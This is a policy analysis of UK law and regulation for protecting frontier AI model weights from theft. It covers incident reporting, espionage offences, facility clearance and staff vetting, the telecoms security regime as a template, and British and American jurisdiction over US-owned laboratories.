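Contracts can fill some of the gaps. A laboratory renting servers will usually want its supplier to report a break-in quickly, and government customers can ask the laboratory to do the same. Cyber insurers commonly refuse to pay if a policyholder reports too late. But a standard commercial contract is likely to require notice only when the customer's own data is affected, so it probably wouldn't cover theft of the weights, which belong to the laboratory. The public can't see most of these contracts, and normally only the parties can enforce them. If the laboratory has a listed American parent, the parent may also have to inform its investors.

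The laboratory could end up reporting one break-in to several recipients with different forms and deadlines. UK Finance, the banking trade body, complained to MPs about this kind of duplication. Spencer proposed that the government review the reporting rules within a year of the Bill becoming law and publish plans for a single reporting channel. A single channel would help engineers who are still trying to get an intruder out, but it would not require the laboratory to report anything it doesn't already have to report.

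### A crime the victim need not report

The theft itself would be a serious crime. Section 2 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, to obtain or copy a trade secret for a foreign power when the person knows or ought to know that they have no authority to do so. A trade secret is information that is not generally known in its field, has commercial value that would suffer if it became generally known, and could reasonably be expected to be protected by its owner. The weights of an unpublished frontier model fit this definition closely.

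The offence can also cover someone acting abroad, but only if a UK person, which includes a company incorporated in Britain, possesses or controls the trade secret. It could therefore cover a theft from DeepMind Technologies Limited by hackers abroad, provided that the company controls the weights and doesn't just have an account that can open them. If the files belong to an American parent and the hackers act from abroad, prosecutors would have to show that enough of the crime took place in Britain, perhaps because the servers were in London.

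None of this requires the laboratory to call the police. The Act punishes the thief and those who help, but a victim who says nothing commits no offence under section 2. By contrast, under the Terrorism Act 2000, a person can commit a crime by withholding, without a reasonable excuse, information that might help to prevent a terrorist attack or catch those responsible. There is no equivalent offence for state espionage against companies.

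### Voluntary reporting

Any organisation can report an incident to the NCSC, even if it has no duty to, and a laboratory whose model weights were stolen by a foreign state would have good reasons to do so. The NCSC offers victims its intelligence about attackers. In 2023 it also agreed with the data protection regulator not to pass on a victim's information without the victim's consent, and the regulator said it would take cooperation with the NCSC into account when setting fines.

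A laboratory would have commercial reasons not to report a theft. The news could unsettle customers, investors and the American government, and would reveal that the laboratory's security had failed against an attacker its own safety framework may never have promised to stop. If the theft was from a research system, the laboratory could also conclude that nobody would ever find out. The agreements that the three London developers signed with the government in 2025 do not commit them to report a break-in, so the decision would rest with the company's executives, the people the news would embarrass most.

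## Facility clearance and staff vetting

To hold SECRET documents entrusted to it by the government on its premises, a company needs government approval for the site, called facility security clearance, and vetting for the staff who handle them. It must also disclose the theft of any such document, though it need not disclose the theft of its own model weights. These obligations come with a contract and are probably the strictest security rules a technology company in Britain can take on.

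### How a site gets clearance

The government classifies its information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, in rising order of sensitivity. A company needs facility clearance, formerly known as List X, only if it must keep material at SECRET or above on its own premises. If its staff read such documents inside a ministry, the company's own site doesn't need clearance.

The Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre* explains that facility clearance is "not available on request" and needs a sponsor. The sponsor is usually a government department, but can be NATO, a foreign government or a cleared company that wants to subcontract some of its work. A laboratory therefore could not get an inspection just as a mark of quality. The restriction makes sense because inspectors judge whether a particular site can protect particular material, and without a contract there is no material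 to protect.

The Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance* (2024) sets out the process for defence contracts:

1. The department chooses a supplier, which does not need clearance in order to bid.
2. The ministry's assurance centre checks the company and its directors.
3. An adviser reviews the site's buildings, management and procedures, and the company pays for any improvements.
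4. The centre grants clearance, and the department can then award the contract.
5. The adviser briefs the company before classified work starts. Inspectors return every two years if the site holds SECRET material, or every year if it holds TOP SECRET.

Each clearance applies to one site. Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, sponsors clearance for the site where the winning bidder will do the work, so approval of a Google data centre would not extend to Google's offices in King's Cross. If the ministry refuses clearance, it may be unable to tell the company why.

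One board member must take responsibility for security, and an employee called the facility security controller manages it from day to day. Both must be British, though they can hold a second nationality, and both need vetting.

Foreign-owned companies can get facility clearance, but at least half of the directors, or of a separate UK management board, must be British nationals living in Britain. If the split is even, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The ministry also considers how much control the foreign owner has and whether there is evidence of espionage against Britain. The British subsidiaries of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore qualify, though they might have to appoint new directors. A cleared company must report changes to its board and any foreign purchase that would take one holder's stake to 5% or more.

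The controller must report a breach to the contracting department immediately. A serious lapse can lead to prosecution and the loss of the company's contract and clearance. Losing clearance would be a disaster for an arms manufacturer, but a fairly mild punishment for a laboratory that earns nearly all its money from private customers.

### What the contract protects

The department uses a security aspects letter to define what the company must protect. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (2026), the letter lists the classified parts of the work, including those the company will produce itself, and the classification level of each.

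If Google DeepMind agreed to adapt Gemini to summarise SECRET intelligence reports, and did the work on one cleared floor in King's Cross, the letter would cover the reports, the summaries and probably the adapted model, which might have memorised parts of the reports. Google DeepMind would have to keep that model away from uncleared staff, and the ministry would rarely let anyone work on it from home.

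The government's rules would protect the adapted model, which would contain most of what makes Gemini worth stealing, but not the original weights on Google's commercial servers or the copies used in research. A spy would therefore have good reason to target those instead.

The ministry could try to list the original weights too, but agreeing would be against Google's interests. Only cleared people who need SECRET material can have access to it, which would be unworkable for a product with millions of users. At the OFFICIAL level, the standard conditions expressly let a supplier use documents it generated outside the contract.

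The Ministry of Defence points out that suppliers can use the same controls to protect their own technology. A laboratory with a cleared floor could therefore keep its best unreleased model there, though this would be voluntary. That might be the most useful side effect of a defence contract.

### Defence contracts that are public

Google Cloud (2025) announced a £400 million contract in September 2025 to provide the Ministry of Defence with a "sovereign" cloud, which gives the customer more control over its data. Government Transformation's *MOD strikes £400m Google Cloud deal to strengthen defence and data security* reports that the service will help Britain and the United States share classified information, and that its users will include defence intelligence specialists. The service will run in British data centres, according to SC Media's *UK MoD strikes £400M cloud deal with Google*.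 Google Cloud says the service uses an "air-gapped" product, which has no connection to the internet.

The contract shows that a Google business works with classified British information, but not which Google sites have clearance, whether the ministry will run Gemini on the system, or whether anyone at Google DeepMind is involved. If the equipment is in the ministry's buildings, Google may not need facility clearance for it.

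It is less clear what defence or intelligence work OpenAI and Anthropic do in Britain. Their 2025 agreements with the government are not defence contracts. Either company could supply a model through a larger contractor, and intelligence agencies seldom publish what they buy. A company may not advertise its facility clearance, because that would help spies identify targets. The lack of an announcement is therefore weak evidence that a company does no classified work.

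### The levels of vetting

Vetting applies to people rather than sites. The government's guidance, *National security vetting*, lists the main levels but gives no minimum period of residence, so the table gives the figures that government job adverts have commonly used.

| Level | Typical access | What it examines | Usual UK residence | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | OFFICIAL material | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | No common figure | None listed |
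| Counter Terrorist Check | Sites at risk of attack, or material useful to terrorists | Baseline checks, a questionnaire, employer's records, all convictions, MI5 records | 3 years | 10 years |
| Security Check | Regular access to SECRET | The above, plus credit history | 5 years | 10 years |
| Developed Vetting | Regular access to TOP SECRET | The above, plus a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees | 10 years | 7 years |

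The baseline standard is an employer's recruitment check rather than a formal clearance. Contractors without facility clearance are reviewed sooner at the two middle levels, after five and seven years. Residence matters because investigators rely heavily on British records, which contain little about recent arrivals. A shorter stay does not always disqualify an applicant, since departments can accept other evidence.

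Individuals cannot request their own vetting. A sponsor must say that the role needs it, and United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), the government's main vetting provider, then investigates. Some defence contractors can sponsor their own staff. The Ministry of Defence's *IPSA Accreditation Guide* (2021) asks them for a defence contract, at least one British board member living in the UK, and at least 20 vetted staff, or a forecast of reaching that number within three years. Under the ministry's *IPSA Policy* (2021), such a company need not hold classified material on site, but must supply vetted workers for classified government or international defence work. An AI laboratory therefore could not use the scheme just to vet the engineers who maintain the storage for its model weights.

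Current waiting times are secret. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) reports that UKSV aimed to complete 85% of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days, and 85% of cases at the two middle levels within 25 days. In April 2022 it completed only 7% of Developed Vetting cases on time, though the share had recovered to 54% by November.

Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, said UKSV had consistently met its targets since April 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025). He would not give MPs the average time for each clearance level (Parallel Parliament, *Vetting*, 2025). The following April, he also would not give the longest recent wait, saying such details could prejudice national security (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). A laboratory should probably allow a month or two for a Security Check, several months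 for Developed Vetting, and longer for anyone who has lived in several countries.

### Extending vetting to people with access to weights

The wording of the vetting criteria is already close to what a scheme for AI laboratories would need. A Security Check is available for people who do not handle SECRET material but could "bring about the same degree of damage". A Counter Terrorist Check covers people with access to material of value to terrorists. An engineer who could copy a model that could help make a biological weapon arguably fits both descriptions.

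The obstacle to vetting laboratory staff is the lack of a sponsoring department. Under the guidance, the department responsible for a post decides whether it needs vetting, and no department is responsible for posts at Google DeepMind. UKSV is not meant to carry the risk itself. According to Parallel Parliament's *Public Appointments* (2026), the relevant department remains accountable for each appointment. A scheme for laboratories would need someone in government to look at an engineer's debts or foreign contacts and decide whether to accept the risk.

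That arrangement is under review. In April 2026 the prime minister commissioned a review of vetting after the case of Peter Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington. Sir Adrian Fulford chairs it, according to *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026). Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, reports that ministers suspended departments' right to overrule UKSV until the review ended. The government does not appear to have published the findings.

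**Legal basis.** The Cabinet Office could offer to sponsor vetting by agreement, much as AISI tests models by agreement. This would be quick, but a laboratory could leave the scheme whenever taking part became inconvenient. Regulations under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might be able to require vetting as a security measure, though they would mostly not cover unreleased models. A short Act about access to the most capable models would provide a clearer legal basis.

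United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) could probably handle the extra applications from frontier AI developers. The National Audit Office reports that UKSV has received about 17,900 applications a year for Developed Vetting and 164,700 for the two middle levels, which include the Security Check. If, say, 300 people in Britain could copy the developers' model weights, putting them all through Developed Vetting would add less than 2% to a year's cases. Giving 3,000 laboratory staff a Security Check would also add less than 2% to the combined total for the middle levels.

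Staff outside Britain are a harder problem. An administrator in California may have access to the same files as one in London, and UKSV has no practical way of vetting a whole American workforce. A British scheme would make the London office a less attractive place to recruit a spy, but would not make offices abroad any less attractive.

Many of the researchers these companies hire grew up abroad, and some have been in Britain for only a year or two. UKSV would find almost nothing in British records about, for example, an Indian engineer who studied in Canada and moved to London eighteen months ago, but this would not reflect on her honesty. UKSV could ask Canada for help, but the laboratory may not want to wait, and she may have an offer from a rival in San Francisco.

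New recruits can accept vetting as a condition of the job, but existing staff never agreed to it, and some would refuse or fail. The laboratory should first try to move them to work that doesn't involve the model weights. If it dismissed them, a statutory vetting scheme would strengthen its position, because employment law treats a legal bar on continuing in a job as a potentially fair reason for dismissal. It would still have to follow a fair procedure, which is difficult when the government will not say why someone failed.

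The Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race. A laboratory that banned Chinese citizens from its storage systems on its own initiative would be taking a serious legal risk. A residence rule is easier to defend, but it would exclude far more foreigners than Britons, so the laboratory would have to show that it was proportionate. The Act has exceptions for proportionate action to safeguard national security and for some nationality and residence rules imposed by legislation or ministers, so a laboratory would be safer applying a restriction required by law than one it devised itself.

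### The nuclear comparison

Civil nuclear sites show how a statutory scheme can work. Under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, operators need an approved security plan, and staff in sensitive roles need approval based on vetting. The guidance requires Developed Vetting for frequent and uncontrolled access to Category I nuclear material, such as two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium. The state vets people who work with plutonium because of what a thief could do with it, even though it is not a classified document. The potential for misuse after theft is also the best reason for vetting people who can copy a dangerous model.

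UKSV investigates the applicant, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) then assesses the result. ONR's *Developed vetting DV clearance applications* (2024) reports that this assessment took an average of 12 days over ten years. ONR can also enforce the wider regime. In 2024 it prosecuted Sellafield, the company that runs Britain's largest nuclear site, for cyber security failings, and a court fined the company £332,500.

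Airports also offer a precedent. Staff who enter secure areas unescorted need an Accreditation Check, a lighter form of vetting tied to aviation security rules, even though most of them work for private companies and never see a classified document.

Model weights are harder to control than plutonium because a laboratory can have copies in several countries, whereas nuclear material stays in a few licensed places and moving it requires equipment and a willingness to take risks. Vetting an employee also does not stop an outsider from stealing that employee's password. AI laboratories lack a specialist regulator, like the one nuclear operators have, that can judge who needs access to what.

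### Whether it would be worth it

The case for vetting is that it draws on information employers can't get. A laboratory can check references, finances and criminal records, as NPSA advises, but it can't search MI5's files, so it could hire someone MI5 already suspects of working for a foreign service and never find out. Vetting also continues after recruitment. People with clearance must report changes in their circumstances, which gives the security team a chance to notice new pressure on them.

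Vetting is imperfect, however, because someone with a clean record can pass and then be recruited by a foreign service three years later. *The Secret History of UK Security Vetting from 1909 to the Present* (2026), a CIA journal review of Daniel Lomas's book of the same name, places Lomas in the middle of a long argument among historians about how much British vetting has achieved.

Researchers also object that the government could end someone's work on frontier models by withdrawing their clearance, without fully explaining why. Most officials would use that power carefully, but a scientist who had publicly criticised ministers might reasonably worry about it. Government staff and contractors can already appeal some vetting decisions to an independent panel, and laboratory staff would need at least the same right.

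A narrow vetting scheme looks defensible. It would cover the administrators and engineers who can take a complete copy of a company's most capable models, but not researchers who only run experiments on them. It would also give laboratories a good reason to limit how many people have that access. The risk is that a company would find it easier to remove that access from London altogether. The weights might be no worse protected, but Britain would have fewer of the jobs it wants and even less control over how the company guards its models.

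## The Telecommunications (Security) Act as a template

Until 2022, British telecoms companies largely decided for themselves how much security was enough, much as AI developers do now. The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* removed most of that freedom. It is the closest British example of a law that makes a small number of private companies defend themselves against foreign states, and much of its structure would suit AI developers. Applying it to them would be difficult because, unlike a phone company's masts, a laboratory's model weights can be moved abroad in an afternoon.

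### Why Parliament passed it

Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, had become a major supplier to British phone networks, and ministers feared that the Chinese state could use Huawei's equipment to spy on or disrupt them. In July 2019 the government's Telecoms Supply Chain Review concluded that existing rules were not "driving the right behaviours", according to the change log for the UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice*. Customers choose a network on price and coverage and can't see how well it would resist a foreign intelligence service, so network operators had little commercial reason to pay for that security.

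The government restricted the purchase and use of Huawei's 5G equipment in 2020, and the Act followed on 17 November 2021. According to *Telecommunications Security Act 2021* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2021), the Act removed operators' freedom to choose their own security measures.

### The layers of the regime

The top layer is a set of broad duties, in force since 1 October 2022. Anyone who provides a public telecoms network or service must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to identify and reduce the risk of a security compromise, prepare for one, and limit the damage if it happens. Linklaters' *UK Telecommunications Security Act 2021 heralds a step change in cyber laws* explains that a compromise includes unauthorised access and a loss of confidentiality as well as an outage, so a theft counts even if it doesn't disrupt the service.

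The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 supplement the Act and took effect the same day. According to Ofcom's summary, they require providers to build and maintain sensitive equipment securely, reduce risks from suppliers, control access to sensitive parts of the network and understand the risks they face. The regulations also bar providers from keeping certain monitoring tools in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia.

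The third layer is a code of practice, issued in December 2022, with 258 technical measures. The Code is guidance, so a company may protect itself in some other way, but Ofcom can demand an explanation. Both Ofcom and the courts must take the Code into account.

The Act requires a telecoms company to reduce security risks, for example the risk that an intruder hijacks an administrator's account. The regulations are more specific and require the company, among other things, to change default passwords. The Code details privileged access workstations, locked-down computers that administrators use only to change the most sensitive systems. Ministers can revise those details without amending the Act.

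The Code sorts companies into three tiers by turnover. In September 2025, Tier 1 (more than £1 billion) had seven companies and Tier 2 (£50 million to £1 billion) had 31. Smaller companies also have legal duties, but the government does not expect them to follow the Code. The original deadlines ran from 31 March 2024 to 31 March 2028, with the later dates mostly for harder measures and Tier 2 companies.

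Ofcom can inspect companies or hire someone else to do so, enter premises and order urgent action, according to its *Draft revised general statement of policy under section 105Y*. The maximum fine for breaching a security duty is 10% of relevant turnover, or £100,000 a day if the breach continues. The maximum is £10 million, or £50,000 a day, for withholding information or refusing to explain a departure from the Code.

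Ministers have a separate power to restrict or ban high-risk vendors' products in telecoms networks when national security requires it. The maximum penalty for disobeying is the same 10%. In October 2022 they used this power to order 35 operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ofcom's *Our network security and network resilience work* describes the regulator's role in these directions as more limited.

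### How it has worked

In its second security report, Ofcom (2026) covers the year to September 2025, by which time it had assessed the first 67 of the 258 measures. Companies had become better at tracking obsolete equipment, testing their backups and managing incidents. They were struggling with three things:

| Problem | Share of Tier 1 | Share of Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to miss deadlines for controlling access to systems | About 50% | About 10% |
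| May not apply supplier checks to other telecoms companies | Just under 50% | About 10% |
| Find security tests before signing a contract uneconomic or impractical | Over 50% | About 25% |

The largest companies did worse on all three, so size and money evidently do not guarantee quick compliance. There are only seven of these companies, so the percentages are rough. Ofcom attributes some of the missed deadlines to companies building long-term systems that would arrive late but solve several problems at once.

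The regime has produced very few reports of spying. In a year when Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, was targeting telecoms networks in about 80 countries, Ofcom received 616 reports of outages and other non-malicious failures but only nine of cyber incidents, four of which probably did not need reporting. Ofcom is checking whether those nine reports reflect the true number of incidents. The year before, it found that companies were less aware of their duty to report intruders who gain access and wait. CMS's *Ofcom consults on updated telecoms security incident reporting guidance* (2026) says the regulator began consulting on clearer reporting rules in May, with a final statement due in the autumn.

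Enforcement has mostly concerned outages and responses to information requests. Ofcom found that BT had breached the Act by not preparing properly for a failure of the 999 service, but did not use its powers under the Act in the year to September 2025. It has since opened cases against BT and Three over lost voice calls, and against Zayo and Tata Communications over their answers to its questions about security.

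The newest case, opened on 27 November 2026, concerns a more basic requirement, the written risk assessment that every provider must carry out each year. Daisy Communications, which trades as O2 Business, could not produce one for 2024 or 2025, according to *Ofcom UK probe O2 Business over missing security compromise assessments* (Jackson, 2026). Ofcom has not reached a conclusion and does not allege that anyone hacked the company. But a formal demand revealed the gap only in June 2026, which suggests that a legal duty has little effect until someone asks for the documents.

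DSIT's *Ofcom security report for the period October 2024 to October 2025* concludes that the framework "is proving effective". That is a little generous, because much of Ofcom's evidence is companies' answers about their own security. Ofcom planned to use inspections and targeted tests more, which should provide better evidence.

### Revising the code

The government consulted on a revised Code from August to October 2025. The changes covered newer technology, hostile states' recent methods and guidance that companies had found unclear. Some respondents complained that Ofcom's monitoring pushed them towards a "checklist", although under the Code they should consider their risks as a whole.

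Ministers conceded several points, according to the UK government's *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026). They dropped a proposed new measure on detecting intruders in signalling traffic and a suggestion that companies restart equipment at least monthly, which risked interrupting service. They also postponed several deadlines to December 2029. The latest date in the original consultation was December 2028, according to Bird & Bird's *Consultation on updates to the UK Telecommunications Security Framework*.

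DSIT's *Explanatory memorandum to the revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2026 (accessible)* (2026) puts the cost of the revision at £1.9 million to £3.2 million per company, plus £285,000 to £445,000 a year. For all 38 companies in the top two tiers, the initial cost would be roughly £72 million to £122 million. These figures exclude what companies had already spent on the first Code. Only seven companies answered the government's cost survey, and some gave estimates many times higher than the rest. DSIT's description of the costs as minor for the industry is fair for BT but less clearly so for a company with £50 million in turnover.

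The government laid the revised Code before Parliament in June 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Telecoms* (2026) predicted that it would take effect around mid-July unless either House objected. On that timetable, updating the guidance would have taken nearly eleven months from the start of the consultation, even without a change in the law.

### Who has proposed something similar for AI

ISPreview's *Ofcom Asks UK Telecoms Providers to Assess Security Risks of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Ofcom asked telecoms companies in April 2026 to assess the risks from frontier AI, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Telecoms companies must therefore prepare for attacks by people using such a model, but the model's developer has no equivalent duty to stop those people stealing it.

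No one appears to have published a detailed plan to apply the telecoms regime to AI developers. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest proposal, a sketch of an American regime based on the rules for industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. Developers would register their models, receive a tier according to risk, and submit a security plan for approval. Inspectors would visit, government hackers would test the defences, and penalties could go as far as an order to suspend operations. Mitch and colleagues expect this option to provide the most security of the four they compare, and to burden the industry most.

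The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow UK law on frontier AI that leaves thresholds and other technical details for later. This resembles the layered structure of the telecoms rules, though the proposal covers model safety rather than model theft.

### An illustrative version for AI developers

The scheme below is an illustration of how the telecoms layers might translate, not a government proposal.

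The telecoms duties apply to companies that serve the public, so copying them would leave out a laboratory that only does research. An AI law would do better to cover any company that trains a general-purpose model above a set amount of computing power, or stores a complete copy of one. The company would qualify if it did this in Britain or let staff in Britain open the model's files. DeepMind Technologies Limited would probably qualify even if it sold nothing, as would a cloud company that stored another developer's weights in London. Ofcom has found that telecoms companies have often failed to supervise one another as suppliers, which is a good reason to cover the cloud company directly.

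The law should regulate the company rather than each model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) identifies serious objections to rules about how people use AI and to rules about individual models. Under a company-wide duty, a laboratory with one qualifying model would also have to protect that model's successor during training, without a new legal decision for each model. The law could exempt weights that the developer has already published.

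A developer's core duty would be to take appropriate and proportionate measures to stop anyone copying, altering or using its weights without permission. The duty would also cover partly trained copies, research copies, and the code and methods needed to make the next model. It would not cover outages, which other rules already address. Because "proportionate" is vague in the voluntary AI code, regulations would specify which attackers each tier had to plan for.

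**Tiers.** Turnover is a poor guide to the harm a stolen model could do, so the tiers would follow computing power and capability. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token of text:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with one trillion weights, all used for every token, on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nine times the 10²⁵ threshold the EU's AI Act has used to presume systemic risk, but just below a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer could deliberately stay below the higher threshold. It could also train a small model on a large model's answers and get much of the large model's ability with far less computing.

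Computing power still has the big advantage that developers can estimate it before training starts. A computing power threshold could therefore be used to place a company in Tier 2, with measures to guard against criminals and ordinary insiders. The company would move to Tier 1, with measures to guard against foreign intelligence services, if tests showed that its model could give serious help with cyber attacks or weapons. All other companies would stay outside the scheme.

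Telecoms companies change tier only after their turnover has passed the threshold for two years in a row, and the Code gives companies entering a tier no extra time to meet deadlines that have already passed. Neither rule would work for AI, because a model can move up a tier on the day someone tests it, when its weights are already worth stealing. A developer that expected to reach Tier 1 would need to have the stronger protections in place before the training run finished.

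**Regulations and code.** Many telecoms measures would need surprisingly little rewriting:

| Subject | Telecoms rule or guidance | Possible rule for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Give people only the access they need | Nobody can copy a full set of weights without a second person's approval |
| Workstations | Use locked-down computers for sensitive changes | Storage that holds weights accepts commands only from such computers |
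| Software accounts | Limit their privileges and change their credentials often | AI agents get separate accounts that cannot export weights |
| Logging | Monitor networks for signs of intrusion | Keep logs where administrators can't erase them, and review large transfers daily |
| Suppliers | Check third parties that have privileged access | Check cloud companies and contractors, and cut their access when the work ends |
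| Testing | Test defences against realistic attacks | Let approved government testers try to steal a dummy set of weights |

The regulations would set the required outcome, such as two people approving the copying of model weights, and the code of practice would describe ways to achieve it. A researcher's stolen password would then no longer be enough for a foreign intelligence service to take the weights. The service would also need the researcher's special workstation and a colleague's approval, and would have to move two terabytes without being noticed in the daily review. A determined state might still manage it, perhaps by recruiting both people.

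The telecoms Code is weakest on that last risk. Ofcom points out that the Code does not explicitly recommend any physical or personnel controls, which the Act and regulations cover only in general terms. A version for AI would have to include these controls, perhaps with the narrow vetting scheme for people who can copy complete models.

**The inspector.** Ofcom already inspects companies' security and would regulate data centres under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but it has little experience of AI laboratories. AISI has that experience, but the Tony Blair Institute argues against making it a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as an independent technical body. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie prefers a single regulator for the design of models, so that several bodies don't solve the same problem in different ways.

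The most workable division of responsibilities is probably close to the one used in telecoms. The NCSC would draft the technical measures, and Ofcom would enforce them through inspections and fines. AISI would advise on which models belonged in Tier 1, because Ofcom is less able to judge this, though the role might make developers warier of AISI.

As with fines under the Bill, a maximum fine of 10% of turnover would do little to deter DeepMind unless the law counted the whole group's turnover. A daily fine of £100,000 adds up to £36.5 million a year, which Alphabet could easily pay. Letting Ofcom order a company to stop moving or copying weights until it had fixed a serious fault would be more effective. The Bill's planned directions on suppliers might make a separate vendor power unnecessary.

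### How well the comparison holds

Telecoms and frontier AI have similar security problems. In both industries a few companies hold something that foreign intelligence services want, and much of the harm from a successful attack would fall on other people. Ofcom supervises 38 telecoms companies under the Code, while an AI scheme with a high threshold might cover fewer than ten, so inspectors could get to know each of them well. Both technologies also change quickly, which is a good reason to keep the technical details out of an Act.

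The telecoms timetable would be far too slow, however. The last of the original deadlines comes eight years and eight months after the 2019 review. A similar process that began in January 2027 would finish in September 2035, by which time every model in use today would be obsolete. Some of that time is for work that a laboratory would not have to do, such as replacing equipment at thousands of sites. A laboratory could restrict access to its weights within months, so the first deadlines could be much shorter. Revising the code quickly enough would be harder, because the telecoms revision took eleven months, which could span several generations of models.

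Telecoms companies and their suppliers have also worked to shared technical standards for decades. AI developers have fewer, and the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* call for information is part of a programme still researching ways to protect model weights. This objection is strong for new methods, such as keeping weights encrypted while chips use them, but weak for workstations, logs and account permissions, which work in much the same way whatever the files contain. The revised telecoms Code takes its guidance on workstations from an existing ETSI standard, which a regulator could already apply to an AI laboratory.

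Ofcom's experience is an advantage that an AI scheme would lack at first, but the telecoms record also shows the limits of that experience. Even Ofcom hears about far more outages, which millions of customers notice, than intrusions. Nobody outside the laboratory notices when a model is stolen, so an AI regulator would have to rely much more on inspections and test break-ins than on reports from the companies.

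Location is the most serious difference. BT's cables and masts are in Britain because its customers are, and selling phone calls here requires a network here. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* raises the corresponding problem for AI, where the developers are scattered abroad and models cross borders easily. Whatever the duty depended on, a developer would have a way out:

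| What brings a developer under the duty | How it could leave | What leaving would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in Britain | Move the files abroad | Very little |
| Staff in Britain who can open the weights | Withdraw their access | Slower research in London |
| Sales of the model in Britain | Stop selling it here | British revenue, and British customers' access to the model |

A law that relied on storage alone would be nearly useless. A law that relied on sales would be harder to avoid, but Britain could lose access to the best models, and the law would not cover a model before its release. Staff access is the best of the three for preventing theft, because a company that withdrew access to avoid the law would at least leave spies in London with fewer people worth recruiting. Google DeepMind would also find this kind of law the hardest to avoid, while OpenAI and Anthropic could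 more easily move the work to San Francisco.

Even then, inspectors would see only part of the system. They could visit King's Cross, examine the workstations and check which accounts could open the weights. If the weights were in Oregon, inspectors could ask Google for its logs and fine the British company for refusing, but they could not enter the data centre unless Google or the American authorities cooperated.

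## British and American authority over US-owned laboratories

A London laboratory with an American parent is subject to both British and American law. British law applies to the subsidiary, its staff and its premises, and to any company that sells a service in Britain. American law applies to the parent, and American export controls apply to the parent's technology even after it leaves the United States. In June 2026 the US government used those controls against Anthropic, and British users lost access to the company's two most advanced models within hours.

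The British government's authority over a laboratory depends on the laboratory's connection to Britain. DeepMind Technologies Limited is a British company, so a British court can fine it and police with a warrant can search its offices, whoever owns its shares. An American company that sells a model in Britain takes on British duties for that service, which can include nominating a UK representative. But fines are hard to collect from a company with no British assets, and a British search warrant has no force in the United States.

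### Power over takeovers

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets ministers "call in" for review a deal that gives someone control of a company or asset, if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security. An investor gains control of a company when its shares or votes pass 25% or 50% or reach 75%, or when it becomes able to materially influence the company's policy. The Act covers foreign companies that operate in Britain or supply goods or services to people there. If a Gulf state's investment fund bought 26% of OpenAI's American parent, British ministers could therefore call in the deal, even though neither party was British.

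Investors must notify the government before they cross a share or voting threshold in a company that does specified work in one of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. A deal that needs approval is void if completed without it. Ministers can also attach conditions to a deal, block it or unwind it, though the UK government's *How the National Security and Investment Act could affect people or acquisitions* says they expect to do so rarely.

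The existing rules cover companies that develop AI to identify people, objects or events, or for advanced robotics or cyber security. The UK government's consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), sets out a plan to refocus the rules on companies that create or modify AI systems and leave out most that only use them. The change was still pending in September, according to BCLP's *UK Investment Screening* (2026). Either version would almost certainly cover a frontier developer.

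Ministers cannot call in Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind for review, because their power covers only deals completed on or after 12 November 2020. For those deals, they normally have to act within six months of becoming aware of the deal and within five years of its completion. The five-year limit does not apply if the investor should have notified the government and didn't.

Ministers can still act long after a purchase is complete. A company backed by Chinese state-affiliated investors bought 80.2% of FTDI, a British chip business, in December 2021. Ministers called in the deal almost two years later and ordered the buyer to sell its stake. The High Court rejected the buyer's challenge, and the government approved a new owner in July 2026.

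DeepMind's merger with Google Brain in 2023 is recent enough to come under the Act. Source code, algorithms and trade secrets count as assets, so the merger might have qualified if it gave another Google company new rights over DeepMind's code. But Google announced the merger publicly, so ministers would struggle to argue that they were unaware of it, and their six months to act probably ran out in 2023.

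The Act is more useful for deals that have not happened yet. The government's sovereign AI fund has invested in Ineffable Intelligence, a London AI start-up, according to Westminster Brief. If an American company tried to buy it, ministers could make approval conditional on limits on who could copy its model weights, or on a promise to report break-ins to the NCSC. Such conditions would be binding, unlike the official advice on AI security, but ministers can impose them only when there is a deal. Theft of the weights does not count as one, because the thief acquires no legal right to them.

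The British government would be unlikely to block an American buyer outright. BCLP reports that the government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, made nine final orders and blocked one transaction. American investors were involved in 28% of the notifications it accepted and 23% of the deals it called in.

### British export controls

Under the Export Control Order 2008, a company needs a licence to send listed military or "dual-use" technology abroad, including by email or by letting someone overseas download it. Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses. The British list has no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models, although it could cover a model designed specifically for a listed purpose, such as guiding missiles. Officials can also require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction.

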